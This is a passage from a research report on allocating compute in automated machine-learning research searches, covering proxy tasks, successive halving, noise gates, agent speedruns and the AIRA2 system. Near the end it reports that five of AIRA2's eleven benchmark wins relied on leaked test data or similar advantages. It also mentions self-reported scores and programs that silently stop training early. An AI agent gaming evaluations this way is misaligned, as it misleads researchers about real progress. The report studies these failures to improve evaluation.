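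The team also scored promising programs on a task about 500 times as large as the proxy. During a search, the proxy score kept rising after the score on the larger task had begun to fall. This happened about 15% of the way through one search and 90% through another. Searches in which it happened later tended to find better optimizers.

The selection formula cannot produce such a fall, because with a positive *r* it predicts that more candidates always help, if only slightly. It assumes that proxy and target scores have the same relationship among the most extreme candidates as among ordinary ones. A long search breaks this assumption because it finds programs that exploit peculiarities of the proxy.

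Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore chose the final program by testing candidates on a series of larger tasks, then removed its unnecessary parts. The resulting optimizer, Lion, moves every parameter by the same amount at each step and uses recent gradients only to decide the direction. It raised the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 2% and cut the compute for one kind of image pre-training to as little as a fifth. Google also uses it in a model for search advertising. Lion trained language models about as well as AdamW or better, but on some large language datasets the difference was not statistically significant. Optimizers found on proxies need especially careful testing across model sizes, according to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of the field.

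### Muon's move to large models

Muon, an optimizer invented by people, also carried over from small training runs to larger ones. Keller Jordan and collaborators developed it in 2024 for the nanoGPT speedrun. Muon averages recent gradients for each weight matrix, then replaces the result with a nearby matrix that has equal strength in every direction. Adam updates the remaining parameters.

Two problems appeared at larger scale, according to *AdaMuon* (2025). The weights could grow too large for the low-precision numbers used in training, and Muon and Adam needed separate learning rates. Researchers at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, solved both by changing the update to

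*W* ← *W* − η(0.2 × √max(*m*, *n*) × *O* + λ*W*)

where *W* is a weight matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, *O* is Muon's update and η is the learning rate. The λ*W* term shrinks the weights a little at every step. The square root is there because the entries of *O* have a typical size of 1/√max(*m*, *n*), so without it the updates would get smaller as models get wider. The factor 0.2 brings them to about the size of Adam's.

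*MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonshot used these changes to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Moonshot's later model Kimi K2 uses the same factor, and DeepSeek-V4 uses 0.18. Some of the leading open models therefore use an idea from a tiny benchmark. However, the speedrun code needed changes, and people had to diagnose the problems in larger runs. Muon is well known because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often speedrun ideas work at larger scale.

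### What autoresearch showed about transfer

Karpathy's autoresearch experiment in March 2026 is the best-known case of an automated search whose results helped in a larger model. In one overnight session described by VentureBeat, the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the validation loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a two-day session, it ran 700 experiments on a 12-layer nanochat model and kept 20 changes. Applying those changes to a larger model cut its training time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight H100s.

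The larger model had 24 layers, according to *train your own chatgpt*, a guide from the software company Apidog. Public models of the two depths, *d12 optimized 286m seed1* and *nanochat-d24* (2026), have 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters, about a fivefold difference. Apidog also reports that a second round of changes from the agent cut the time further, to 1.65 hours.

The result is more convincing because the agent selected changes by validation loss, while the 11% improvement is in the time the larger model takes to beat GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. A user of the project worried that so many experiments would "spoil" the validation set, but changes that only suited the validation text would probably not have helped on the benchmarks. Some of the gains also came from correcting oversights in the code, and such corrections are more likely than finely tuned numbers to help at every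 size.

The 11% gain is for all the changes combined, so it cannot show that the improvements "transferred perfectly", as VentureBeat wrote. A few changes may account for most of it, and others may have no effect on the larger model or make it slightly worse. Estimating *r* would require measuring the effect of each change at both sizes, ideally including some of the 680 that the agent rejected, since some of those may improve the larger model.

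According to Kahn, Karpathy wrote that agents could improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate or has a more efficient proxy, such as training a smaller network. When agents use a proxy, the result depends on how well it predicts the target. The larger model's training run used about 16 GPU-hours, roughly 200 times as much as a five-minute run on one GPU. GPT-4.5's training used at least five million times as much as the larger model's.

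## Ways to get more from a limited evaluation budget

A search can select which candidates get training runs, although those runs will still take compute and give noisy results. Most methods for selecting candidates are older than language models, and a script can apply them.

### Screening in stages

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's staged tests an evaluation cascade. A candidate reaches the next test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. Each new program also runs at a small scale first, which catches faulty code. If three stages cost *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, and shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the candidates pass the first two, the average cost of a candidate is

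*c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*c*₃

Suppose a one-minute check rejects the broken half of the candidates, a one-hour training run rejects nine-tenths of the rest, and the final run takes 100 hours. The average candidate then takes about 5.5 hours, so a budget of 10,000 GPU-hours covers about 1,800 candidates, compared with 100 if every candidate got the final run.

Graded scores help in the early stages too. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of −10,000 or lower for code that fails the basic checks, but 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests.

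A fixed passing score becomes too easy as the candidates improve. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a program search for reinforcement learning algorithms, changes the passing score during the search. It trains every candidate for 50,000 steps with one seed, promising ones for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the five best of those for a million steps with three. The last stage takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours per candidate, so the first, with a sixtieth of the steps, should take 4 to 10 GPU-minutes. To pass the first stage, a candidate has to beat the current leader's score at 50,000 steps. If no candidate does, the best of the round still advances while the quota lasts.

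Successive halving needs no pass mark. In the version in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), the script splits the budget equally between rounds. In each round it gives all remaining candidates the same amount of extra training and then drops the worse half. Here is an invented run with eight candidates and 24 GPU-hours, which allows three rounds of 8 GPU-hours:

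| Candidate | Loss after 1 hour | Loss after 3 hours | Loss after 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| B | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| C | 1.15 | 1.04 | stopped |
| D | 1.16 | 1.06 | stopped |
| E | 1.19 | stopped | stopped |
| F | 1.22 | stopped | stopped |
| G | 1.25 | stopped | stopped |
| H | 1.31 | stopped | stopped |

B wins, and the search has used 24 GPU-hours instead of the 56 it would take to train all eight candidates for seven hours. The saving grows with the number of candidates. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with 81 candidates, where each round keeps the best third and triples their training. Even if every round restarts training from scratch, the whole search uses only as much compute as five full runs.

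Now suppose that E learns slowly at first and would have reached 0.90 after seven hours, making it the best candidate. Halving dropped it after one hour because it was 0.03 behind D. More seeds would not have prevented this, since E's score after one hour really was worse. Early scores were also misleading in *Auto-Research Arena*, where the ten-minute programs won early but lost to the original program after an hour.

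*LCDB 1.1* (2025) measured how much crossing learning curves affect successive halving by running it on two groups of learning algorithms. Where the curves rarely crossed, halving almost always picked the best algorithm or the runner-up. Where they often crossed, it did so less often, and its choices were clearly worse. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) used halving to choose a training setting for image generators and robots, which took about half as much compute as trying every setting. Halving matched or beat the reference method on most tasks but missed the best setting on one robot task.

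Hyperband extends halving to reduce the risk of dropping slow starters too early. It runs several schedules that train candidates for different lengths of time before the first cut. If a full run takes 81 units of training, its five schedules start 81 candidates on 1 unit, 34 on 3, 15 on 9, 8 on 27 and 5 on the full 81. Together they use nearly five times as much training as the first schedule alone. Only 13 of the 143 candidates get at least a third of a full run before the first cut, and whether a slow starter is among them is a matter of chance.

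A search can also rank candidates by their predicted final score instead of their current one. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (2025) tests this with 256 candidates. The predictor learns from between 8 and 64 completed runs. If the first round trains each candidate for 1/256 of a full run, ordinary halving of 256 candidates uses at most nine full runs' worth of compute, so adding even eight completed runs for the predictor nearly doubles the total. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) combines the scores with prior beliefs about which settings are good, which lets the search stop a round early. This helps only if the beliefs are roughly right.

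### More ideas or more repeats

According to the selection formula, ten to twenty runs per candidate was best in the nanoGPT speedrun example. The table applies the formula to 1,000 runs and somewhat larger true effects, half as large as the noise of a single run (*s* = 0.5σ). Gains are measured relative to the average idea.

| Candidates × runs each | Share of score variance that is real (*R*) | Expected true gain of the winner |
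|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.20 | 1.45*s* |
| 250 × 4 | 0.50 | 1.99*s* |
| 100 × 10 | 0.71 | 2.12*s* |
| 50 × 20 | 0.83 | 2.05*s* |
| 10 × 100 | 0.96 | 1.51*s* |

Trying everything once loses almost a third of the best available gain. Any number of repeats from 4 to 20 works about equally well, so a precise value of *s* isn't needed at this noise level.

The search can also split its runs unequally. It could try 500 ideas once, then give the best 50 ten more runs each and choose the winner using only those new runs. This also uses 1,000 runs, and a similar calculation gives an expected gain of about 2.5*s*, better than any equal split in the table. The method is successive halving with repeats in place of longer training. Every run is full length, so ideas that start slowly are not a problem. It needs some extra scripting, and it may discard a good idea that has an unlucky first run.

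When a language model writes the code, there is a third thing to repeat. In *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), Ning, Zhong and colleagues had language models write several programs for each idea, 3,048 attempts in all, on 31 tasks with small tables of data. Programs for the same idea typically differed by about one percentage point of accuracy. If an idea gets *J* programs with *K* seeds each, the variance of its average score is

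σ_M²/*J* + σ_R²/(*JK*)

where σ_M is the spread between programs and σ_R the spread between seeds. More seeds shrink only the second term, while more programs shrink both. Ning and colleagues found that one seed per program is best until writing a program costs about 9.5 to 13 times as much as a training run. This implies that the variance between programs was five to six times the variance between seeds. Large training runs cost far more than the code, which favours one seed per program even more strongly, though seeds may matter more there than in these small models.

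However, more repeats did not clearly lead to better choices. Choosing between ideas based on one program each worked about as well as using the average of five. Repeats help little when a small set of candidates has one clear winner or several equally good ones. The winning programs beat newly written programs for the same idea by about 0.4 points on average, mostly because of a few tasks, so it is safer to keep the winning code than to implement its idea again.

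### Noise gates

A noise gate reruns only the candidates whose results are in doubt. Gao, Fang and Zitnik's *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (2026) uses one with a team of AI agents that all build on the current best program, the champion, but a script could apply the same gate. Let Δ be a candidate's gain over the champion and σ the standard deviation of the score across reruns of the same code.

- If Δ is more than 2σ, the candidate becomes the new champion.
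- If Δ is between 0 and 2σ, the candidate runs again with a second seed and replaces the champion only if both runs beat it.
- If Δ is zero or less, the gate rejects the candidate.

The gate estimates σ from its own reruns, so calibration costs no extra runs. Each rerun gives two scores, *a* and *b*, for the same code, and after *n* such pairs the estimate is

σ = √( Σ(*a* − *b*)² / 2*n* )

The gate uses a cautious default until it has three pairs, then switches to this estimate and stops updating it after five. Even with five pairs, the typical error in σ is about 30%.

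Suppose the champion's recorded score equals its true average. A useless change then has a 2% chance of passing the gate at once and a 48% chance of a rerun, which it wins half the time, so it passes about 26% of the time, compared with 50% if the loop keeps whatever scores better. A change with a real gain of half σ passes the gate about 50% of the time, compared with 69% without it. The gate therefore stops about half of the useless changes that would otherwise get in, but it also rejects some real improvements. If the champion's recorded score was above its true average, the gate rejects more of both.

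Gao and colleagues tested the system on Karpathy's five-minute training task. It started from a champion with a validation loss of 0.9777, accepted 7 of 93 changes and reached 0.9730. A single agent running Karpathy's original loop from the same champion accepted none of its 100 changes. Gao and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.0007, so the total gain is nearly 7σ and probably real. The average accepted change gained only about 1σ, which is within the range where the system uses a second run to decide. One of the seven was a new measurement of the starting champion.

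The results don't show how much the gate contributed. The single agent's best attempt scored 0.9783, worse than the champion, so no acceptance rule could have helped it, and the difference came from better proposals. Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, including the shared records and the agents that analyse results, but not the gate.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, check for seed noise after the search instead. Their agent tunes spacecraft controllers and searches freely, evaluating each candidate with a single run. Afterwards, a script measures the seed noise, retrains the best configuration on new seeds, and removes the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter. On both of their problems, the final controller's advantage was many times the noise. This audit takes a small, predictable number of runs and can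 reject a lucky winner, but it can't recover a better candidate that the search dropped.

### Comparing candidates on the same seeds

The number of runs needed to confirm a small gain also depends on how the search compares the two recipes. Suppose it trains the old recipe and the new one with the same seeds, subtracts the scores within each pair and averages the differences. If the two scores in a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of one difference is

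2σ²(1 − ρ)

while for unrelated runs it is 2σ². A shared seed can make both runs lucky or unlucky together, and subtracting removes the part of the luck they have in common. In the nanoGPT speedrun example, confirming a gain of 0.0005 took 82 runs per recipe. With a ρ of 0.5 it would take 41, and with a ρ of 0.1 it would take 74.

For training runs, ρ may well be low. Training amplifies small disturbances, and a new optimizer changes every update from the first step, so the two runs soon drift apart even if they start from the same parameters and see the data in the same order. A pilot with about ten pairs would give a rough estimate of ρ. Noise from the choice of validation questions is easier to remove, because when two models answer the same questions, unusually easy or hard questions affect both scores. Ning and colleagues use this when they compare rules for choosing ideas. They judge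 every rule against the same set of freshly written programs, so any luck in that set affects all the rules alike and cancels out of the difference.

Pairing adds almost no compute, because the search can train the old recipe once per seed and reuse those runs for every candidate. But this reuse means that if the old recipe was unlucky on those seeds, every candidate looks better than it is. A long search will also find candidates that suit those particular seeds. The winner therefore needs to be compared with the old recipe again, with both trained on new seeds.

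### Weighing gain against run time

The machine learning agent MARS penalizes long runs only mildly. At its weight of *w* = −0.07, a four-hour run needs a score about 10% higher than a one-hour run's to rank equally. It builds a tree of programs and mostly extends the branches with the highest rewards, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried.

With the penalty, 19.5% of the programs the search tried improved on the best so far, compared with 16.1% without it. That difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Chen and colleagues also tried a weight of −0.15, and the search then favored trivial programs that ran quickly. The right weight probably depends on the task, and finding it requires running whole searches.

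On MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions with 24 hours and one GPU for each, MARS won a medal in 56.0% of its attempts, compared with 37.8% for AIRA-dojo, another research agent, and 32.4% for AIDE. All three used the same language model. MARS also writes its code in separate modules and keeps notes on what worked, so the penalty explains only part of the lead. With an older model, a four-hour version of MARS won medals in 28.4% of attempts for $9.60, while AIRA-dojo won them in 24.4% of attempts in 24 hours for $39.

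### Predicting results before running them

Bayesian optimization chooses each run using a statistical model that predicts, from the results so far, the score of every untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. The script runs the most promising setting, counting uncertainty as a reason to try it, and updates the model with the result. Updating the model and choosing the next setting take little compute compared with a training run.

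Freeze-thaw Bayesian optimization trains many candidates briefly, pauses them, predicts how each learning curve will continue and resumes the most promising one. Unlike halving, it never drops a candidate permanently, so it can return to a slow starter if the shape of its curve suggests later improvement. *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) trains the predictor on artificial curves, which take very little compute to produce, but handles at most ten settings per candidate. *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) removes that limit with a predictor less than a tenth as large, which did about as well on three standard benchmarks. On 86 image tasks with 33 settings each, it did better overall than Quick-Tune, a method trained beforehand on related tasks.

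These predictors need each candidate to be described as a list of settings, such as learning rates and layer widths. But a program search may rewrite the optimizer or the whole training script, and a list of settings can't describe those changes. A language model can make predictions by reading the code instead.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight Kaggle tasks, then trained the modified programs. Five models predicted the new score from each change in advance. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49 with the real outcomes. This is a correlation of 0.7, so on average the idea it ranks highest should achieve about 70% of the gain of the best idea. In the selection formula, the prediction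 works like a noiseless proxy run with *r* = 0.7. When the spread of true effects is half that of the noise, a search would need about four real runs per idea to rank ideas equally well.

Predictions are likely to be less accurate in a search for small gains in a good recipe. Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score as often as changes that would improve it, so the effects varied widely, and large effects are easier to predict. *R*² also ranged from 0.94 for Opus 5.5 on one task to 0.02 for another leading model on a different task. All five models underestimated how much the changes would affect the score.

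Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used such judgements inside a search. At each step, AIRA-dojo wrote 15 candidate programs instead of one, a language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and only the winner ran. The model ranked programs instead of predicting their scores because its score predictions were unreliable. On 20 research tasks with 24 hours each, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711. Running all 15 programs and keeping the best, without counting the extra time, would have given 0.748, so the predictions captured about 40% of the possible gain. The modified search matched the original agent's 24-hour result after about 15 hours. A version in which the model planned and ran small pilot experiments before choosing reached 0.729, but it did not rely on prediction alone.

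### What the rules take for granted

Most of these methods divide compute among candidates that have already been proposed, and a fixed rule can do this. Halving needs only a sorted list, a noise gate needs a few comparisons, and a language model that ranks programs returns its choice to a script. A fixed search loop can therefore use all of them without the proposing model controlling what runs.

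Changing the evaluation rule during the search may work better than keeping it fixed. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model decide whether each candidate gets a full evaluation, a partial one or none, following a written strategy that the model revises as results come in. In one run, the strategy began by testing widely and ended by discarding most proposals. To find out what the strategy misses, the system also evaluates 30% of the candidates it would have skipped. EvoAlloc needed 59% to 82% fewer full evaluations than ShinkaEvolve to reach the same score, and it did better than a version with fixed written instructions.

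The tests covered circle packing and agent scaffolds for mathematics problems, with no model training. The count excludes the 50 evaluated candidates that Dai and colleagues used to write the first strategy. A script could also become stricter as its budget runs down. Even here, the language model only chooses among three actions for each candidate and does not design the tests.

These rules, fixed or revised, help only if some candidate has a large enough effect. Otherwise, a better allocation just finds the best of a poor set, which is why EvoRank ran its pre-check before the search.

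The rules also need a proxy that there is reason to trust. Halving uses a short run as a proxy for a long one, MARS favours whatever trains fast, and a noise gate confirms a gain only at the size of the run it repeats. None of these methods can detect when a ranking from five-minute runs is wrong for a model trained for a month, because none of them uses results from month-long runs.

Finally, the code has to do what its description says. In a side experiment by Bansal and colleagues, some programs set their own time limit, stopped before training had finished and fell back on a trivial prediction. The script would record the idea as bad even though it was never tested. *RLDISCOVER* checks for these silent fallbacks by reloading each winning program and comparing it with the starting one, but someone had to think of that check in advance.

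## What agents gain by planning their own experiments

The allocation rules in a fixed search loop work only if someone has already chosen the proxy, checked the code and decided what a bad score means. An agent that plans its own experiments can do this work itself during the search. It can build a small test for a doubtful step, find out why a run failed, judge whether a bad score is due to the idea or only to one implementation of it, and revisit an old result after the recipe has changed. Recent experiments suggest that this helps most when each evaluation takes a lot of compute.

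### Eighteen models on one speedrun

In August 2026, Prime Intellect reported 153 runs in which research agents, using 18 language models, worked alone on the optimizer track of the nanoGPT speedrun. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs, a newer version of the H100, for up to eight days, and no internet access. Its goal was to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. A fixed script confirmed each record with eight training runs, using the margin for luck described earlier.

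The agents started from a tuned recipe that needs 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600, so there were 690 steps to gain. The instructions said that a better method existed but gave no hint of what it was. These are some of the results on Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the study's leaderboard:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best record | Share of the 690 steps gained | Agent time |
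|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Each recipe passed the eight-run test, so the improvements are real, but the ranking of the models is less certain. Two runs with the same model and the same software differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, while Fable 5 and Opus 5 differed by 35. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after a day, and continued only the best. If results are normally distributed and 54 steps is a typical difference, the standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of three runs would be expected to finish about 41 steps ahead of the model's average. Neighbouring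 models could easily swap places if the runs were repeated. The gap between the top and bottom models is too large to be explained by luck, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether Prime Intellect equalized time, experiments or output tokens.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resemble published ones. Prime Intellect had cut off internet access partly because agents in its earlier experiments seemed to concentrate on existing submissions. In the May 2026 experiment, Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human recipe at the time. By August the human record was 390 steps lower.

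Still, agents have improved quickly. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that leading models struggled to re-create known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. In Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, cited by Prime Intellect, agents with eight GPUs and about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

It is hard to say whether the agents are cheaper than people. METR proposes measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which humans make more progress per dollar than an agent. METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement on the speedrun costs $2,500 in human labour. Fable 5's best run cut the number of steps by 17% and used about 1,700 GPU-hours, or about $3,300 at $2 an hour for an H100, plus the cost of the language model. But gains are easier to find well behind the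 record, where the agents started.

### Similar ideas, different experiments

Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and the better ones got more out of them by experimenting more carefully.

The instructions included an estimate of the seed noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs tended to rank near the top. An accurate estimate saves compute, because one that is 20% too high makes an agent plan 44% more runs than it needs to confirm a gain.

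In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that rerunning a recipe on the same seed changes the loss, but much less than changing the seed does. The instructions had deliberately left this out. An agent can therefore compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller differences with the same compute. Several models redesigned their screening to use such comparisons. Like any comparison on shared seeds, this probably works best for small changes to a recipe. Prime Intellect does not report how strongly the results of different recipes on a shared seed were correlated.

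The stronger models retested borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. The weaker ones dropped whole families of ideas after one seed and discarded gains that were too small to set a record on their own. They also treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea. xAI's Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a useful technique, because of scaling errors in its own code.

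The stronger models also revisited old results. After each accepted change, they removed the parts of the recipe one at a time and dropped any that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new form of normalization made them useless. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning β₂, a setting that controls how long past gradients influence the optimizer, under a new recipe. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. One late retest gained 31 steps.

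A script could do some of this. A noise gate can trigger the extra seeds, and removing ten components one at a time with three seeds each takes only 30 runs. Testing rejected ideas in pairs is harder to script, because fifty ideas form 1,225 pairs. At the 1.4 GPU-hours per run of the May experiment, trying each pair once would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, as much as Fable 5 used in its whole run, so something has to choose which pairs are worth trying.

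Good experimental habits correlated with good results, but the study does not show how much the habits contributed, because a stronger model may also write better code and make better guesses. A clearer test would be to give a weak model the same rules for repeats and retests and measure how much the gap in results narrows.

### Small simulations before GPU runs

Several models built small simulations to examine a mechanism before using more GPU time on it. According to Prime Intellect, they did this inconsistently, but it often helped them better understand what they were changing.

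In one example, Kimi K3 tried SOAP, a published optimizer that rotates each gradient into new coordinates before scaling it. Training ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for Muon, a gap large enough to suggest a bug. Under a rule that keeps only changes that improve the result, SOAP would have been recorded as a failed idea. Kimi K3 instead tested its code on a tiny problem in which the optimizer had to recover a random matrix from noisy gradients. After 400 steps, its SOAP code still had 79% of the original error, while plain gradient descent had less than 1%.

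The simulation also let Kimi K3 inspect the updates, which were almost at right angles to the gradient. The code kept running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and it rotated both whenever the coordinates changed, which works for the gradients but not for their squares. Kimi K3 kept rotating the first average but rebuilt the second in the new coordinates each time, and the updates pointed in a useful direction again. In real training, the loss fell to 3.57. This was still far worse than Muon, so Kimi K3 dropped SOAP. Other faults or poor settings could explain some of the remaining gap, but the second result is much better evidence about the idea than the first.

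Another simulation was fast and precise but gave a misleading result. Muon uses a short approximate calculation to even out the strength of its updates, and Kimi K3 searched for coefficients that would make this calculation more accurate. The new coefficients narrowed the range of strengths from 0.68–1.13 to 0.999–1.001. In training, however, the loss rose from 3.28684 to 3.28895. If each figure comes from one run, the rise of 0.0021 is only slightly larger than the typical difference between two unrelated runs of the same recipe. Either way, the more exact calculation did not bring a large gain, so exactness was a poor proxy for training loss.

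Prime Intellect describes five such simulations in detail, and none of them led to a better recipe. They mostly helped the models repair or reject ideas with fewer GPU runs. This is valuable in a search where each run takes over a GPU-hour, and it would be more valuable if each took a week.

### Agents inside a scripted search

The Prime Intellect study gave each agent control of the whole search, while Meta's AIRA2 gives agents control of only one part, so the effect of that control is easier to measure in AIRA2.

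*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes AIRA-dojo, one of the systems that MARS was compared with. It divides a research agent into a search policy, which picks the program to work on next, and operators, which are the prompts that tell a language model to draft, debug or improve a program. The team tested combinations of policies and operators on 22 Kaggle competitions. With the operators from AIDE, more sophisticated search policies brought no gain. With the same simple policy, better operators raised the share of attempts that won a medal from 39.8% to 45.5%. The best combination reached 47.7%.

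Toledo and colleagues also found that the programs with the best validation scores were often not the best on the test data. Choosing the final program by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. They interpreted this gap as overfitting, in which a long search adapts to the particular validation data.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) try to remove three bottlenecks. First, a single GPU running one experiment at a time may test only 1 to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy tasks. Second, unreliable validation scores mislead the search. Third, a model that gets a fixed prompt and replies once cannot investigate a problem step by step.

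AIRA2 combines a fixed search loop with agents. A script keeps the population of programs and picks a parent whenever one of eight workers is free. The program ranked *r* out of *N* has a chance of being picked proportional to (*N* − *r* + 1)⁵. With ten programs, the best becomes the parent 45% of the time and the second best 27%. In 15% of cases the script picks two parents to combine. Each worker is an agent with its own GPU that decides how to improve the program it receives. It can inspect the data, run small experiments, read logs and fix errors before it submits a new version. The script then scores that version and adds it to the population.

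Hambardzumyan and colleagues score candidate programs with a method they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search, they split the labelled data at random, and they use the same split for every candidate. The agents train on 80% of the data. Each candidate's score on another 10% guides the search, and the agents see that score but not the correct answers. The last 10% serves only to pick the final program. In earlier systems, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores.

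The team tested AIRA2 on MLE-bench-30, a set of 30 Kaggle competitions, with three attempts at each. The main measure is percentile rank, which is 100 for first place on the competition's leaderboard and 0 for last. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model, AIRA2 averaged 71.7 after three hours, 81.5 after 24 and 83.1 after 72. The best competing system, CobraAgent, reached 72.7 in 24 hours.

Much of this lead comes from compute. AIRA2 used eight GPUs and CobraAgent one, so the fairest comparison is with AIRA2's three-hour result, which is about equal to CobraAgent's. With the older Gemini 3.0 and one GPU each, MARS scored 60.4, and AIRA2 scored 56.8 after 24 hours. CobraAgent won medals in 78.9% of attempts against AIRA2's 72.2%, although AIRA2 won many more golds. AIRA2 was handicapped by holding back a fifth of the training data for scoring.

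Hambardzumyan and colleagues then removed one part at a time from the Gemini 3.0 version. Each figure below has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Agents score their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| No evolution, every program starts from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
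| Single prompts instead of agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

Reliable scoring mattered most in long searches. According to the paper's table, it added 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, though the text reports 13.0 and 18.4. Without it, the system stopped improving after the first day. Extra GPUs helped a great deal, but only when the workers built on each other's programs. A search on eight GPUs without evolution ended at about the same level as a search on one GPU with it.

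Replacing single prompts with agents had the smallest effect. The gain was 5.5 points after three hours, 3.2 after 24 and 2.3 after 72, the last well within the noise. Single prompts could catch up because the script passed each attempt's output and error messages to the next. Agents therefore seem to have saved time more than they improved the final result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think agents would help more on tasks that require a wider range of tools.

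Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude from these results that the decline earlier attributed to overfitting came from evaluation noise, such as lucky data splits. Test results kept improving over time when the final program was picked by its score on the search's 10% of the data. They would have got steadily worse if the search had adapted to that data. Picking by score on the untouched 10% gave programs that were hardly better. The experiment fixed several faults together, including changing splits, self-reported scores and bugs that produced perfect scores, so it does not show how much each contributed. A much longer search could still overfit.

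Agents can still gain unfair advantages under fixed scoring. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. The team read all the code and found that five of those 11 successes relied on leaked test data, models that had probably seen the benchmark, or similar advantages.

An agent can help when a score is misleading, as in one competition to predict magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms. One agent gave the model an additional quantity to learn during training, and the score fell. The script later chose this weaker program as a parent. The next agent read the log and noticed that training had used 15 minutes of a nine-hour limit and that the loss was still falling. It concluded that training had stopped too early, trained a larger model for longer and won a bronze medal. Later versions reached gold, and no other system in the comparison won a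 medal on this task. The team chose this example because it went well. The result depended on both parts of the hybrid, because the script kept the failed program and the agent worked out why it had failed.

### Hypotheses against sampling

If agents help by reasoning about results, more systematic reasoning might help further. Smith (2026) tested this in *The Little Scientist* with a loop based on the scientific method. Before each change, the agent had to write a hypothesis and a numerical prediction. After the test, it had to explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stalled, a second agent proposed a new way to look at the problem.

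The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The loop produced a new algorithm that beat STREME, a standard tool, on 132 datasets. The new algorithm's average score was 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also ran 11 times as fast.

Smith then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Smith ran ten versions of the loop ten times each and scored 15 programs per run. For comparison, Smith had the same language model write programs without seeing its earlier attempts, and calculated the expected best score among 15 of them. This experiment used a smaller benchmark of 15 datasets.

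| Method | Score after 15 programs | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 | 111 million |
| Best of 15 separate attempts | 0.846 | About 15 million |
| Loop with only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 | 6.9 million |

Seven of the ten loops failed to beat the separate attempts. The real score fell inside the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and removing the predictions did no harm.

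The simplest loop's advantage also disappeared on 53 harder datasets that the search had not used. The best program from the simple loop scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the full method and 0.876 for the best separate attempt. Three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve, reached 0.85 to 0.86. A variant of CodeEvolve had the highest score, 0.882, but two more runs of it scored 0.805 and 0.702. Smith concludes that such agents mainly sample and recombine what they learned in training, as they already do in evolutionary search.

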